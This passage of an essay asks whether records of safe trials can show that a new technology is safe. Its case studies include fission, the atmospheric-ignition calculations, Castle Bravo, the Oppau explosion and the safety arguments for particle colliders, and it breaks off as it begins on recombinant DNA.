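old points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. They also checked collections of images that researchers use to train and test AI systems, and found that new images nearly always lay outside the hull of the training images. Good image classifiers still label most of them correctly.

The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly in every direction, but real designs aren't. Bridges with longer spans tend to be heavier, for example, so their measurements vary in fewer independent ways than a list of dimensions suggests. Even so, almost any design described in enough detail will be outside the hull. If the hull marks the limit of what has been explored, nearly every new design is unexplored, including a great many harmless ones, so being outside the hull isn't a sign of danger.

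For many purposes, combination coverage is a better measure than whether a point lies inside a shape. It is the share of possible pairs, triples and larger groups of values that people have already tried. The household had tried three of the four on/off pairs for its two products, so its coverage of pairs was 75 per cent, and the untried pair was the dangerous one. A manufacturer could do the same count for its past products before launching a new one. It would need a list of settings, but no theory of how the parts interact.

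Choosing that list takes some understanding, because a quantity such as speed has too many values to test. Testers divide it into a few classes and assume all the values in a class behave alike. If the Ariane engineers had listed only the velocities that Ariane 4 reached, they could have covered every combination and still lost Ariane 5. To add the right class, they would have had to ask what happens above 32,767. Leaving a quantity off the list, such as isotopic purity in 1900, doesn't lower the coverage figure either. So 100 per cent coverage can't show that a design stays within what has been tried, but a missing pair is a reason to run another test.

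### From ordinary failures to extreme ones

Even a low rate of interaction can produce many interacting pairs. At 7 per cent, the workshop with 1,000 harmless parts would have about 35,000. Most of the interactions would presumably be mild, but an average doesn't show how bad the worst would be. Cedergreen's three groups contain 318 pairs. Even if none of them had been a thousand times as toxic as predicted, by the rule of three the true rate of such pairs could still be nearly 1 in 100, which would mean more than 4,000 pairs in the workshop.

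The software figures are also a limited guide to untried technology, because they cover only failures and so don't show how often a new combination fails. The 97 per cent is the share of failures that need at most two settings, and we can't work out from it what share of combinations are dangerous. The figures are more useful for deciding what to test. They suggest that checking every combination of up to six settings will find most of the faults in ordinary software, provided that the testers know the settings and can recognise a wrong result. The testers also have to survive the test, which is a safe assumption for software but may not be for a dangerous technology.

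The harms in these records also had limits that didn't depend on how the parts interacted. A faulty hip implant injures only the patient who has it. A gram of pesticide in a pond can't poison a continent, even if a second chemical makes it ten times as toxic. Low rates of interaction are decent evidence about other hazards with this kind of limit, but much weaker evidence about a chain reaction or an epidemic, which can grow from a very small start.

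## Weapons: fission, the hydrogen bomb and ordinary explosives

Nuclear fission is the best-documented hazard that can grow from a very small start, and several experts misjudged it. Ernest Rutherford had a good reason to call the idea of useful nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933. Physicists were then releasing nuclear energy by firing protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released.

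Leo Szilard thought of a way to do without the beam. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction would supply its own projectiles. Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this. Physicists found in early 1939 that uranium did, soon after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons split it.

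Rutherford's experience was a good guide to protons but not to neutrons, which fits the view that dangerous technology requires an untried dimension of design. But he already knew about neutrons, because James Chadwick had discovered them in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. He could have listed neutrons as a new dimension without seeing why they mattered.

Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, was also doubtful after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that when Szilard wanted to keep the research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if people may die of it.

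### What decides whether a chain reaction grows

Physicists call *k*, the average number of further reactions that each reaction triggers, the *multiplication factor*. A uranium fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Some of them escape, and some end up in atoms that don't split. If *p* is the chance that a neutron causes another fission, then

*k* = 2.5 × *p*,

so *k* is exactly 1 when *p* is 40 per cent. At 39.6 per cent, *k* is 0.99 and the chain dies out after about 100 neutrons. At 40.4 per cent, *k* is 1.01 and the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. A difference of less than one percentage point in *p* separates the two cases.

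Someone who knows this can use harmless trials to find the threshold. Below it, if one neutron leads to *N* in all, then 1/*N* = 1 − *k*, which falls steadily to zero as *k* approaches 1. In 1942, Fermi's group in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers, counted the neutrons as the pile grew, and used this relation to predict the size at which the reaction would keep itself going. The reaction became self-sustaining on 2 December. Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* credits Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years earlier.

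Every layer would have looked equally harmless to a visitor without a neutron counter. Fermi's group learned much more from the same trials because they knew what to measure.

### A reaction that ran down

Science News published *Long-Sought Chain Reaction in Fission of Uranium Found* in February 1940. Three months later, Harrington told Scientific American readers in *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (1940) that the reaction "runs down and stops like an unwound clock". Anders Sandberg used Harrington's article to illustrate his three conditions for applying evidence of safety to new cases.

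The evidence came from Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, who put uranium oxide in ordinary water and measured how many neutrons each fission led to. According to notes on Harrington's article on the website Fermat's Library, ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that *k* stayed below 1. *Don't Worry* recounts that the French team warned that their result might hold only under the conditions of their experiment. Harrington reported this warning but added that most scientists thought the result was very likely true in general.

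The French team kept looking for better conditions and obtained the world's entire supply of heavy water, 185 kilograms. Heavy water slows neutrons, as ordinary water does, but absorbs far fewer of them. When Germany invaded France, two of the team took the supply to England.

Harrington's mistake is a fairly easy test of the coverage argument, because one experiment covers almost nothing. Admiral Leahy, who was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, had much more experience. But the explosives he knew, though varied in many ways, were all chemical. That mattered because fission releases about 20 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

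### Was separated uranium something new?

Uranium is a strong example for the view that dangerous technology requires an untried dimension of design. A lump of natural uranium can't sustain a chain reaction, whatever its mass, shape or chemical purity, because the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs too many neutrons. To make a uranium bomb, people had to change the proportion of isotopes, which nobody had done before.

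But nature had changed it. The readily fissile isotope, uranium-235, decays faster than uranium-238, so its share falls over time. From their half-lives, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 *t* billion years ago was

ratio then = ratio now × 2^(*t*/0.704 − *t*/4.47).

Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium today. By this formula, it made up about 3.7 per cent two billion years ago and about 24 per cent when the Earth formed.

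This was enough to start several natural reactors at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. Groundwater seeped into rich uranium ore and slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium-235. When the heat drove the water out, the reaction stopped until the rock cooled and the water returned. The reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. French scientists discovered them in 1972 after noticing that uranium from Oklo contained slightly less uranium-235 than normal.

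The main ingredients at Oklo, uranium oxide and ordinary water, were the same as in the Paris experiment. The most important difference was that uranium-235 was about five times as common at Oklo. So there had already been a natural exception to the result that most scientists in 1940 thought was very likely true in general.

Oklo is a good reason to call separated uranium a range extension, since the makers of the bomb raised the proportion of uranium-235, which had been much higher in the past. But because fission had occurred there without an explosion, someone who knew about Oklo in 1940 could easily have used the coverage argument to conclude, wrongly, that a bomb wouldn't work. The natural reactors depended on water to slow the neutrons, and heat shut them down. A bomb uses fast neutrons in concentrated material, and the reaction is over before the material has flown far apart.

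There is also a case for recombination. Fermi's reactor combined natural uranium with graphite, the material in pencils. Neither can sustain a chain reaction alone, but together they can, much like the interaction in the bucket of cleaners. The reactor was also partly a range extension, because the graphite had to be unusually pure. Reactors turn some uranium-238 into plutonium, which hardly exists in nature and can fuel a bomb. So a new arrangement of fairly ordinary materials supplied the exotic ingredient for one kind of nuclear weapon.

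Whether separated uranium involved an untried dimension of design depends on whether we count natural variation as a trial. People had never varied the proportion of isotopes, but it had varied in nature over part of the range. To decide whether the dimension was untried, we have to know that isotopes exist, that they decay at different rates and that one of them splits more easily, and those facts are already most of what we need to see the danger.

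### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would fuse their neighbours in a chain reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk this.

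The project's physicists were satisfied that it wouldn't happen before they tested the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report known as LA-602. They calculated how fast fusion would heat the air and how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. They called the ratio between the two the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

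If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out, much as a fission chain does when *k* is below 1.

They chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided with enough energy, and that all the energy released stayed in the air nearby. Energy losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a low of only about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

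Besides overcoming the margin of 1.6, which seems small when the whole world is at stake, a bomb would have to heat enough air. Konopinski and his colleagues found that the fast particles from the fusion reactions would travel about 57 metres, so a smaller ball of air would lose most of its energy to the surroundings. A ball with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ atomic nuclei. Heating just the nuclei to the most dangerous temperature would take about 10²⁰ joules, or over 20,000 megatons of TNT, about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

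They also considered the hydrogen in steam rising from the oceans, and a further cooling effect that would make the reaction even harder to sustain. But they left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Later evidence has strengthened the argument. Physicists have since measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and an online writer who redid the calculation in 2026 points out that they probably never fuse more than half as readily as Konopinski and his colleagues assumed. If the rest of their calculation is right, this roughly doubles the safety factor, to more than 3. The writer also doubts Compton's later story that the physicists had calculated a chance of slightly less than three in a million, which seems reasonable because LA-602 compares amounts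 of energy and doesn't give a probability. But the writer's claim that the probability was zero goes further than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was nearly as confident. undefined314, a Physics Forums user, quotes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said the calculation had shown that setting fire to the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible". *Atmospheric Ignition* (Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea, 2024), an article in an undergraduate physics journal, puts the probability at about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁸. That figure depends on the calculation being right and doesn't include the chance that somebody left out a reaction, which is the more realistic worry.

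The flash of the Trinity test was so long and bright that James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, at first thought the atmosphere had caught fire, despite the calculation that it would not.

### Castle Bravo

The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 left a reaction out of their calculations. They expected the test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, but it released about 15. The excess was about 600 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the explosion left a crater nearly two kilometres wide.

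This was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to react and thought lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons can split lithium-7 too, and this produces more fuel for fusion. The explosion supplied enough fast neutrons to make a large difference.

Radioactive debris from a U.S. bomb test contaminated Rongelap Atoll and exposed the people there to dangerous levels of radiation, according to Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026). It also fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year.

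This is a good example of an interaction. Lithium-7 was a known ingredient and harmless enough in ordinary conditions. The flood of fast neutrons arguably took it far outside its tried range, which would make this a range extension inside the bomb, like the velocity reading in Ariane 5. Either way, the explosion was much larger than the designers expected because of an ingredient they had put in themselves, not a newly discovered one.

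Castle Bravo also shows the risk of relying on knowledge of the mechanism. Its designers understood fusion much better than Leahy did, but still underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of 2.5. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy gained from fusion by the same factor, the safety factor would have been 0.64 instead of 1.6, and the gains would have exceeded the losses.

This comparison is a little unfair to LA-602. Konopinski and his colleagues were looking for the worst case, so they exaggerated the reactions they were unsure about. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict what would happen, and they wrongly treated one reaction as negligible. Even with a safety factor of 0.64, a bomb would have had to heat an enormous ball of air. An argument from the mechanism is much safer when it has several independent margins and when people assume the worst about what they don't know.

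### Twenty thousand safe explosions

The German chemical company BASF had a far longer safety record at its Oppau factory than anyone had for nuclear weapons. The factory made a fertiliser from equal weights of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and ammonium sulphate, which can't. The fertiliser set hard in storage, so workers loosened it with small explosive charges. They had done this at least 20,000 times without trouble.

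On the morning of 21 September 1921, one of these charges set off part of the 4,500 tonnes of fertiliser in a silo. Kristensen (2016), in *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster*, gives the official count as 559 dead or missing and nearly 2,000 wounded. Only about a tenth of the fertiliser in the silo exploded, and more than 7,000 tonnes in the silo next door didn't explode.

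According to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, BASF had tested mixtures in 1919 and concluded that this one couldn't explode. It also analysed the fertiliser regularly to check its proportions. BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion* quotes Carl Bosch, the head of the company, as saying at the memorial service that the fertiliser had become "a grim enemy for reasons we do not know". The German parliament's committee of inquiry concluded that nobody could reliably determine the cause.

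The committee's technical experts got closer to an answer. Several months before the disaster, the factory had begun drying the fertiliser by spraying it into the air, which produced a drier powder that looked like snow. The average proportions of the two salts stayed the same, but experiments after the disaster showed that physical properties such as texture could affect how easily the mixture exploded. Hermann Kast, the explosives chemist who wrote the final technical report, blamed the new drying process.

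*Oppau 1921* (Hörcher, 2016), a review by a BASF employee, adds another likely cause. The spraying also produced a fine dust, which settled around the edges of the silo and probably contained too much ammonium nitrate. The regular analyses used average samples, so they could have missed it. Hörcher thinks a charge set off the dust, which then set off some of the ordinary fertiliser. He says nobody can prove this, because the explosion destroyed the material that could have settled the question. Kristensen puts more weight on the texture, but he also thinks there may have been too much ammonium nitrate in places.

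Kristensen strongly objects to the popular version of the story, in which workers blasted the same material tens of thousands of times until it exploded by bad luck. Most of the safe shots were on fertiliser from the old drying process. Workers had fired 100 to 120 shots into the first sprayed fertiliser from this silo, in May and June. The factory then changed how it sprayed, and they probably fired 13 shots into the new heap on the afternoon before the disaster. The first shot the next morning seems to have set off the explosion. (Hörcher puts the disaster at the second blasting operation after the new process began. This fits Kristensen's account only if we count a round of shots as one operation and leave out May and June.)

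The table shows how much this matters. It gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of the next shot, using the rule of three, or the exact formula where the number of shots is small.

| Shots we treat as comparable | Number of safe shots | Upper bound on the risk of the next shot |
|---|---|---|
| All shots at the factory | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Shots into sprayed fertiliser in this silo | At least 113 | 2.6% |
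| Shots into the latest heap | About 13 | 21% |

The next shot looked very safe by the first count, but the last count could hardly rule out a one-in-five chance of disaster. Nobody at the factory thought they had to choose between the counts, because they believed they were blasting the same fertiliser as before.

The safe shots into sprayed fertiliser gave little warning either. If each had carried a 1 per cent risk of an explosion, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of getting through all 113 without one. Kristensen reports no incident in those shots, so nobody seems to have noticed any weaker signs of the danger.

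Oppau partly supports the coverage argument, since the old fertiliser had been safe to blast and the disaster followed soon after BASF changed the drying process. The new process was an obvious sign of novelty, and BASF could have restarted its count of safe blasts from zero. ARIA notes that the company ran no new tests on the fertiliser after the change.

Other things had changed too. The factory had switched to a different brand of blasting explosive early in 1921, and had introduced a bonus for producing more. The summer was also exceptionally hot and dry. If people had to restart the count after every change, they would hardly ever build up a useful record, so they have to decide which changes matter. The experts of the time would probably have decided wrongly, because they thought the risk of explosion depended almost entirely on chemical composition, which hadn't changed on average.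 According to Kristensen, a good theory of why texture matters came only in the 1940s and 1950s.

New tests might not have been enough either. Kristensen thinks that most of the experiments after the disaster used too little material to show reliably what a large heap would do. British investigators tested the fertiliser in a form that was less likely to explode, mistakenly believing it was more likely to. Still, a careful trial of the new product, well away from people, would have been much better evidence of whether it was safe to blast than 20,000 shots into the old one.

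### Which position each case supports

These cases help show how familiar things can turn out to be unexpectedly dangerous. They can't show how often this happens, because people remember them for being surprising. The table lists a verdict on each case.

| Case | Position it supports | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Separated uranium | Danger needs an untried dimension | Moderately: people had never changed the proportion of isotopes, but nature had, and nobody could have named the dimension in 1900 |
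| Fermi's reactor | Known parts are enough | Moderately: fairly ordinary materials sustained a chain reaction together, but the reactor wasn't a bomb |
| The predictions of Harrington and Leahy | Only knowledge of the mechanism can tell | Strongly for Leahy, who had long experience of the wrong mechanism; weakly for Harrington, who relied on one experiment |
| Atmospheric ignition | Only knowledge of the mechanism can tell | Strongly: physicists settled the question by calculation, with large margins |
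| Castle Bravo | Known parts are enough | Moderately: a familiar ingredient multiplied the explosion, but everyone already knew that the bomb was extremely dangerous |
| Oppau | Only knowledge of the mechanism can tell | Strongly: the safe shots were reassuring only to people who didn't know that texture mattered |

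## Physics experiments and the record of nature

At Oppau, people counted 20,000 safe explosions without checking whether the next one was comparable. Physicists who defend particle colliders also rely on a count of harmless trials, but they have argued for decades about whether the trials are comparable. Theirs is probably the most careful use of the coverage argument.

A collider accelerates two beams of particles and crashes them into each other. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, recounts that in 1999 people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), about to start up at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might create black holes. People later had similar worries about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN first switched on in 2008.

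Critics feared three outcomes. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might turn the ordinary matter around it into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. A stable microscopic black hole might settle inside the Earth and consume it. And if empty space isn't in its lowest-energy state, a collision might trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

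### Cosmic rays as earlier trials

Cosmic rays have been colliding with matter for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can supply. To compare the two, physicists use the energy in the centre-of-mass frame, which leaves out the shared forward motion of the colliding particles, because that energy can't go into making anything new. Suppose a proton with energy *E* and momentum *p* hits a proton of mass *m* at rest. In units where the speed of light is 1, *E*² − *p*² = *m*², so

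(centre-of-mass energy)² = (*E* + *m*)² − *p*² = 2*Em* + 2*m*².

The last term is negligible when *E* is large, which leaves √(2*Em*). For a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts (eV) and a proton mass of about 9.4 × 10⁸ eV, this is about 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). The LHC's designers planned to reach the same energy with two beams of only 7 TeV each, which is possible because beams that meet head-on have no net forward motion.

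*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety report, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least this energy have hit the Earth. The LHC's two largest detectors were each expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in total, so the Earth alone has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The table gives the report's counts and the upper bound on the risk of one more programme, calculated using the rule of three.

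| What the cosmic rays hit | LHC programmes completed | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at that bound, among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 240,000 |
| The Sun | 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 24 |
| All stars in the visible universe | 10³¹ | 3 in 10³¹ | Practically none |

The Earth's survival is much less reassuring than it sounds, so the argument has to rest on the survival of the stars. But the last bound holds only for a catastrophe that we would notice if it had happened even once. That is true of vacuum decay, but not of the loss of one star in 10²². If we would notice only the loss of one star in a thousand, the bound is about 1 in a trillion per programme, since each star has been through about a billion programmes.

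Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied the argument to vacuum decay in 1983, when physicists were proposing RHIC. They counted collisions in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated those figures in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Brookhaven commissioned. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above have happened in our past light cone, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned for RHIC. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. RHIC mostly collides gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, so the bound for gold is weaker, at 2 in 10²⁶.

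### The difference in speed

Cosmic rays match the LHC in energy, but their products move much faster. A heavy new particle may come out fairly slowly when two equal beams meet head-on, but one made when a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest carries the ray's forward momentum. By the formula above, making a particle of mass *M* takes an energy of at least *M*²/2*m*. For a mass of 14 TeV, that is about 7,500 times the particle's rest energy, so the particle travels within one part in 100 million of the speed of light.

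A fast-moving black hole might pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from a collider might get trapped inside. In that case, the Earth's survival would show only that fast-moving black holes are harmless. The argument doesn't have this problem when applied to vacuum decay, because the bubble would expand at the speed of light whatever the speed of the particles that created it.

Jaffe and colleagues had already addressed the difference in speed when they considered strangelets. They used the Moon, which has no atmosphere and plenty of iron in its soil. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron there about 10²⁸ times, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. But a fast strangelet would probably break up in the lunar soil before it slowed down enough to do harm. Allowing for this, they put the risk over RHIC's lifetime below 2 in 10¹¹ if those iron collisions are a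 fair comparison. If only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold at RHIC's full energy are comparable, the lunar record gives no useful limit, because their upper bound on the risk is then 1.

The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a more pessimistic assumption, that strangelets always come out at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then have been moving fast enough to break up, so they turned to cosmic rays that hit each other in space, which sometimes leave slow products. Dangerous strangelets would have drifted into newly forming stars and made them explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to be common. From this, they calculated that the risk from RHIC was at most 2 in 100 million.

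This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do harm at RHIC but would decay harmlessly in space. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario was contrived, but conceded that on worst-case assumptions there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

They relied mainly on theory instead. A strangelet is cold and loosely bound, while a collision is extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Results from RHIC later supported this reasoning. According to Ellis and colleagues, the mix of particles produced there matched a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. They also concluded that strangelets would be even less likely at the LHC than at older, lower-energy machines. Raising the collision energy beyond the earlier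 range should therefore reduce this hazard.

### Stars dense enough to stop a black hole

For black holes, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, looked for places where the difference in speed wouldn't matter. Under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow it, but physicists expect such tiny black holes to evaporate almost instantly. Giddings and Mangano assumed instead that the black holes would be stable and asked what would happen next.

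An electrically charged black hole would slow down as it passed through matter. The Earth could stop one with a mass up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence against any danger from charged black holes.

A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity, so it would hardly slow down in the Earth or the Sun. By a rough estimate, it would travel through about 3 million kilometres of rock like the Earth's before stopping, compared with about 1.5 kilometres in the core of a white dwarf, the burnt-out remnant of a star, and less than a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star, which is denser still.

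Giddings and Mangano divided the theories according to the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth wouldn't grow significantly before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed dense stars long ago. The two ranges overlap, so every theory they considered falls under at least one of the arguments.

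They chose assumptions that counted against safety, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. Magnetic fields can drain a cosmic ray's energy before it reaches a star's surface, so they picked white dwarfs with weak fields and listed eight, including one about 2.5 billion years old. With three extra dimensions, the slowest stage in the destruction of a white dwarf would take at most 80 million years.

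With four or more extra dimensions, the heaviest black holes could pass through even the densest white dwarfs, so Giddings and Mangano needed neutron stars for their bound. The magnetic fields of neutron stars are too strong for most cosmic rays, but many neutron stars have a companion. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would travel into the neutron star unaffected by the field. This bound is less certain because it depends on how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons.

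The simplest version of the argument overlooked one dimension, the speed of the products. In the Earth's record, products as heavy as the LHC's heaviest had always been fast. Physicists filled this gap with other cases from nature, but they needed to know how a black hole slows down and grows to tell which cases were relevant.

Physicists may have to redo some of this work for a larger collider. CERN's 2025 feasibility study for a Future Circular Collider describes a ring about 91 kilometres around, which could eventually collide protons at about 85 TeV. A cosmic ray needs about 4 × 10¹⁸ eV to match that. Some cosmic rays have more than 10²⁰ eV, so collisions at this energy already happen in nature. But the number of rays above a given energy falls roughly with the square of the energy, or faster, so about 1,500 times fewer have hit the Earth with enough energy to match the new collider than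 to match the LHC. At the new collider's energy, the Earth has had the equivalent of about 70 programmes with the LHC's number of collisions, compared with 100,000 at the LHC's energy.

Giddings and Mangano's stopping calculations also end at 14 TeV. With two extra dimensions, a 14 TeV black hole takes ten times as much matter to stop as a 7 TeV one. If this trend continues, the heaviest black holes that an 85 TeV collider could make would pass through white dwarfs as well. The new collider's safety case therefore needs its own calculation, though this doesn't mean the collider is dangerous.

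### How small the risk has to be

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent argues that people were too easily satisfied by small bounds on risk. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's bound of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, allows for 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that RHIC would have got permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven reviewers at first called a bound of 1 in 5,000 comfortable, but dropped such remarks after he criticised them.

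Kent bases a stricter standard on British guidance for nuclear waste, which in effect doesn't accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone on Earth, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, with 10 billion people living for a century each, the catastrophe would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives tightens the limit to about 1 in 10²² per year.

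One reply is that a bound on the risk isn't an estimate of it. Kent agrees, and says that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He asks only whether the bound is reassuring by itself. Another is that asteroids already pose an extinction risk of perhaps one in a billion per year, so a smaller risk hardly matters. Kent answers that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, and that people may be able to deflect asteroids anyway.

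Kent seems right that the strangelet bounds weren't enough without the theory. The vacuum decay bound is much stronger and, taken at face value, meets even his strictest limit.

### Survivors and their evidence

The online critic's objection that survivors will always find no catastrophe in their past applies fully to vacuum decay, which would leave no observers. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005).

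Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by asking when observers should expect their planet to have formed. If a catastrophe destroyed any given region of space once every 100 million years on average, the chance that a region would last an extra billion years would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed very early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded from this, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

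We can use their limit instead of our survival in Hut and Rees's argument. If we spread the 10⁴⁷ iron collisions evenly over the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, a limit of one catastrophe per billion years gives a bound for RHIC of about 3 in 10³⁵. This is only about 15 times weaker than the original figure, so the objection, though correct, makes little practical difference here. It also doesn't apply to the Moon, white dwarfs or neutron stars, because we would still be here if a distant star had been destroyed.

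### Errors in the argument itself

Nobody should take a figure like 3 in 10³⁵ literally. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The earlier calculation about a million safe trials that might not be comparable has the same structure.

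A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also separate errors in the theory, the model and the calculation, since a report can get two of these right and the third wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues allowed for an error in their model when they left open the possibility that the air could burn in a more complicated way.

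The best reply is to make several independent arguments. If a second argument for the same conclusion also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The overall risk then falls to about 2 in a billion, half of which is the reported figure. Sandberg, on the same blog as *Don't Worry*, suggests that using several independent arguments may be the only reliable way to conclude that something is safe.

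The black hole case comes fairly close to this ideal, because Giddings and Mangano designed the argument from dense stars to work even if black holes don't evaporate. The strangelet case is weaker because, as Kent notes, its bounds depend on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could undermine the bounds too.

Kent's standard would be hard to meet even with good independent arguments. With the same made-up chances of error, it would take four such arguments to bring the risk from flawed arguments down to 1 in 10¹⁵. But the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also a guess, and may be much too high. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and a neutral black hole would have to form, fail to evaporate, get trapped and grow quickly before it could hurt anyone.

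### Conditions that nature may never have tried

Some experiments have no known natural counterpart. The Boomerang Nebula, the coldest known natural place, is about one degree above absolute zero. Physicists have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero. At such temperatures, some kinds of atom form a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which they all share the same quantum state.

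In 2001, physicists in Colorado used a magnetic field to make the rubidium atoms in a condensate attract each other. The cloud collapsed and threw out a burst of atoms, and the physicists called this a "Bosenova", after a supernova. The LHC cools its magnets with about 100 tonnes of superfluid helium at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, and some people feared that the helium might explode in a similar way.

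Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath answered them in *There Is No Explosion Risk Associated with Superfluid Helium in the LHC Cooling System* (2008). The rubidium collapsed because a magnetic field can change how its atoms interact, through an effect called a Feshbach resonance. Ordinary helium has no nuclear spin and lacks the internal structure that this effect requires. Its atoms repel each other whatever the field, so they can't collapse in this way. Their nuclei also can't fuse, because at low temperatures they have too little energy to overcome their electrical repulsion.

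This argument meets Sandberg's first condition, that nobody can change the relevant circumstances, because no magnet can give a helium nucleus the spin it lacks. It doesn't cover other ultracold materials, which need their own analysis. Laboratories had handled superfluid helium safely since the 1930s, but a critic could say that they had never put so much of it around such powerful magnets. Fairbairn and McElrath explain why neither the larger quantity nor the stronger magnets could cause a Bosenova.

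## Biology experiments: recombined genes and mirror life

Well before physicists used cosmic rays to defend their colliders, biologists were debating what had already happened in nature. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant DNA*. They had to decide whether this was new and dangerous or something bacteria had been doing for billions of years.

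### Had nature already run the experiment?

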